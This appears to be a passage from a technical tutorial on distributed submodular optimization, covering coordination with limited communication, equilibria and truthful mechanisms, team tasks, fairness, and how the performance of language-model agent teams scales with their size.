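*The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) gives tighter limits, which depend roughly on the largest set of agents that can't see one another's choices. In one of its examples, four agents choose among five targets. The second takes a valuable target without knowing that the first has already taken it, and the fourth duplicates the third's choice in the same way. They collect 6 points, compared with 8 if everyone saw all earlier choices and 9 in the best plan.

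If communication is limited, the best design splits the robots into equal groups that share everything internally and nothing with other groups. With r groups, the robots are guaranteed at least 1/(r + 1) of the best plan's value. Each robot's estimated gain from its choice, based on the information it has, is at least what its part in the best plan would add to the final result. Within a group, these estimated gains sum to the group's own value, which is at most the total value, so over r groups they sum to at most r times the total. Adding the best plan's choices to the robots' choices would therefore add at most r times the total, so the best plan is worth at most r + 1 times what the robots achieve.

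If each link lets one robot see one other robot's choice, ten robots choosing in turn need 45 links for each to see every earlier choice. Splitting them into two groups of five, with links only within each group, reduces the number to 20 but lowers the guarantee from a half to a third. With three groups, 12 links are enough and the guarantee is a quarter. The best possible guarantee is the same for any number of links from 12 to 19, so a designer with 15 available could use 12 without lowering it.

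Robots that rarely duplicate one another's work need less communication. If the curvature is c, each choice adds at least 1 − c of its standalone value whatever the others do, so robots that don't know one another's choices achieve at least 1 − c of the best total. With full information, the guarantee is 1/(1 + c). At c = 0.2, communication raises the guarantee only from 80% to about 83%.

Waiting for a turn also takes time, and a moving target may be gone before a robot gets to choose. In *Optimistic Distributed Submodular Coordination with Applications to Multi-Target Tracking with Multiple Robots*, Sharma, Navsalkar and colleagues (2026) let all the robots choose at once. Each robot then learns what its neighbours did, works out how much each of its own possible actions would have added, and favours the better ones in the next round. The robot also uses forecasts of how the targets will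 move, but a bad forecast affects only the round in which the robot uses it.

In simulations where a quarter of the targets tried to escape, this method tracked targets more closely than a sequential method that used the same kind of forecasts, by 27% with 20 robots and 39% with 50. It also sent about half as many messages per round. The robots could revise their choices up to 11 times as often, which more than made up for choosing without knowing one another's current decisions.

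Continuous greedy has a better guarantee but needs more communication, because the agents must exchange descriptions of nearly every item they might choose. *Adaptive Threshold-Driven Continuous Greedy Method for Scalable Submodular Optimization* (2026) reduces this communication by having an agent consider further items only when its current candidates add too little. In a test on choosing representative animal photographs, this version scored about as well as the full method and needed much less communication.

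### Agents with their own interests

So far the agents have worked for a common goal. Drivers, advertisers and contractors instead pursue their own earnings, and they may settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can earn more by changing only their own choice. Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that every such equilibrium is worth at least half of the best total under three conditions:

1. The total value is monotone and submodular.
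2. Each agent earns at least as much as its choice adds to the total, given what the others do.
3. The agents' earnings together are no more than the total value.

The proof resembles the one for greedy selection. At an equilibrium, no agent would earn more by switching to its part in the best plan, so by the second condition that part would add at most what the agent earns now. The third condition limits the agents' total earnings to the current total value, so these additions also sum to at most that value. By monotonicity and submodularity, the best plan is worth at most the current value plus these additions, which is at most twice the current value.

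The loss can reach half. Suppose four neighbourhoods have 100 customers each, and a food truck earns only from customers the other truck doesn't reach. Truck A can serve neighbourhood 1, or both 2 and 3. Truck B can serve neighbourhood 2, or both 1 and 4. If A serves 1 and B serves 2, each has 100 paying customers. If A moved to 2 and 3, it would share neighbourhood 2 with B and still have only 100 paying customers, and the same is true for B. Neither truck gains by moving alone, although if both moved they would serve all 400 customers instead of 200.

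Rewarding each agent with exactly what its choice adds to the total value also ensures that an equilibrium exists. Every switch that raises an agent's reward then raises the total by the same amount, so the agents can't keep making such switches forever.

The third condition fails if a company pays every robot operator for each target tracked, regardless of who else is tracking it. If the company pays slightly more for the shared target than for the others, all ten robots will follow it and achieve about a tenth of the best total. This can also happen when robots can't see one another.

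### Getting honest bids

Suppose Ann and Ben want the jobs for themselves, and only they know the values in the table. If the jobs are free, Ann can claim to value everything at ten times its real worth and get all three, for a total value of 25.3. The standard remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each bidder the value that the others lose because that bidder takes part. A bidder's value minus the charge then equals the total value minus an amount the bidder can't influence. So if the mechanism always finds the best division, each bidder does best by reporting their true values.

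However, finding the best division is NP-hard, and when a greedy algorithm divides the jobs instead, a bidder can gain by lying. Suppose the jobs come up in the order 3, 2, 1. If both bidders are honest, Ben gets job 3, worth 11 to him, and Ann gets jobs 1 and 2, worth 15.2 to her. Without Ann, Ben would have had jobs worth 21, so she pays the difference of 10 and gains 5.2 overall. If Ann overstates the value of job 3 by 2, she gets jobs 2 and 3, worth 20.2 to her, and Ben gets job 1, worth 10 to him. She then pays 11 and gains 9.2.

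Ann's lie happens to produce the best division, but she could plan it only because she knew Ben's values. A bidder who lies based on a wrong guess about others' values may make the division worse, and when bidders lie, the guarantee of one half no longer applies to their true values.

Other payment rules can make honesty the best policy, but they may guarantee a much lower total value. Shahar Dobzinski proved this in 2011 for mechanisms that can only ask bidders what particular sets of items are worth. If honesty is the best policy whatever random choices such a mechanism makes, it needs exponentially many questions to guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best total for m items. For 10,000 items that is about 1%, compared with 63% when bidders are assumed to be honest. Mechanisms that can also ask which items a bidder would buy at given prices do much better.

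Suppose a company has $100 to spend on photographs of equal value, and five photographers have costs of $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50, which only they know. If the company knew these costs, it could pay exactly those amounts and buy the four cheapest photographs. If it instead pays whatever the photographers ask, they will overstate their costs.

In 2010, Yaron Singer showed how to stay within a budget while giving sellers no reason to overstate their costs. In this example, the company finds the largest k for which the kth-lowest asking price is at most $100/k. Here k is 3, because the third-lowest price, $30, is below $100/3 ($33.33), but the fourth-lowest, $40, is above $100/4 ($25). The company pays each of the three cheapest photographers $33.33, the highest price at which any of them would still have been chosen. Asking for more than their true cost therefore can't raise their payment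 and could lose them the sale. The company gets three photographs instead of four. Singer proved that a mechanism of this kind guarantees a constant fraction of the best value for any monotone submodular function, although the fraction is smaller than when costs are known.

### Jobs that need two agents

The guarantees fail when a job needs several agents at once. Suppose two robots can each deliver a parcel, which is worth 1, or lift a beam together, which is worth 10. One robot can't lift the beam, so the first to choose gains nothing by going there and delivers a parcel. The second then does the same. They achieve 2 instead of 10, and a larger reward for the beam wouldn't change either choice. The robots' trips to the beam are complements, like the two coins in the exclusive-or example.

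Rewarding each robot for the value its choice adds doesn't help either. If both are delivering parcels, a robot that switches to the beam alone gets no reward, so it is an equilibrium for both to keep delivering parcels.

One remedy is to treat each assignment of a pair of robots to a job as a single option. "Robots 1 and 2 lift the beam" is then one option worth 10, and greedy picks it first. No robot may take part in two chosen options. If the value of the completed jobs is monotone and submodular in these options, greedy achieves at least a third of the best possible total. Each option it picks conflicts with at most two options in the best plan, one for each robot, and neither would have added more value than the option greedy picked at that step. The best plan is therefore worth at most greedy's total plus twice that total.

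For jobs that need up to t agents, the same argument gives 1/(t + 1). But the number of possible teams grows quickly with t. Fifty robots can form 1,225 pairs and more than two million teams of five, so the method works best when teams are small or only a few combinations make sense.

### An agent left with nothing

The allocation with the highest total value can also be very unequal. Suppose ten jobs are each worth 1.1 to Ann and 1 to Ben, however many jobs each of them already has. Giving all ten to Ann produces a total of 11, while an even split produces 10.5. A manager who maximises the total would leave Ben with nothing for a gain of less than 5%.

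Diminishing returns often prevent a lopsided split, because a job adds more value when given to an agent who has few. Where they don't, the manager can introduce them by maximising the sum of the square roots of the agents' values. This objective is still monotone and submodular, so the greedy algorithm still achieves at least half of its maximum. In the example, greedy would give the first job to Ann and the second to Ben, and end with five each. However, the guarantee applies only to the sum of square roots, so it doesn't ensure a minimum for any particular agent.

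Maximising the value received by the agent who has least would address this directly, but that objective, like the one for placing sensors against an attacker, is not submodular. SATURATE handles the sensor problem by placing extra sensors, but a manager dividing a fixed list of jobs has no extra jobs to assign.

Leaving a software agent idle does it no harm, but an uneven division can still delay urgent work. If each of the ten jobs takes an hour, Ann needs ten hours to do them all, while two agents sharing them evenly need five. The total value doesn't reflect this delay unless the objective also rewards finishing early.

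### Teams of language models

In all these problems, an extra agent can't lower the best possible total, because the others can carry on as before while the new one stays idle. But language-model agents working in a team usually read one another's messages, so an extra agent affects everyone else's work.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy tends to rise and then fall as a team grows. On abstract algebra questions, teams of two, four and eight agents based on Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8%, 72.5% and 64.7%. The study attributes the decline to coordination, because accuracy also declined when the length of the text the agents read was held fixed. The evidence from any one subject is limited, since these percentages match 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51, and the drop from four agents to eight may be only four questions. But accuracy in college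 physics also fell at eight agents, after staying level from three to six.

Losses can be much larger when each agent holds only part of the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared such teams with a single agent that had all the information. Teams of two lost 15–49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of 50 lost 80–100% on the harder tasks. These results are a good reason not to split up information that one agent could read, but they don't show how a team would do on a job too large for one agent.

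In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), doubling a team from 10 to 20 agents cut a measure of efficiency per agent from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 44.6% to 18.4% for o3. Total output generally still rose for capable models, so these results mostly fit diminishing returns. But larger teams of models that cooperated poorly could break down completely, which violates monotonicity.

Adding agents can bring diminishing gains and then losses. Suppose the first four agents would add 20, 15, 10 and 5 points without interruptions, but the time each pair spends on messages lowers the team's score by 2 points. The agents then add 20, 13, 6 and −1 points, so three agents are best. The number of pairs grows faster than the team, from 6 for four agents to 28 for eight. With the messaging loss subtracted, the team's score still has diminishing returns but is no longer monotone, so a developer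 should stop adding agents when the next one no longer helps. Agents based on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so later ones add even less.

The best team size depends on the task and on how well a single agent already performs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with the same tools and computing budget for each. Coordination helped less once a single agent performed well, and its overhead reduced performance more on tasks that relied heavily on tools. Errors spread further in teams where no central agent checked the work.

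Better organisation can postpone the decline. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that a structured team, modelled on a surgeon with assistants, kept overhead under control as agents were added. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) replaces fixed workflows, central coordinators and direct messages with a shared medium. This is meant to keep the amount each agent has to read from growing with the team, and to keep poor work from burying useful results. On all four tasks, performance improved up to eight agents, and the system continued to scale up to 128. It outperformed the other designs with less computation and kept working when some agents dropped out mid-task.
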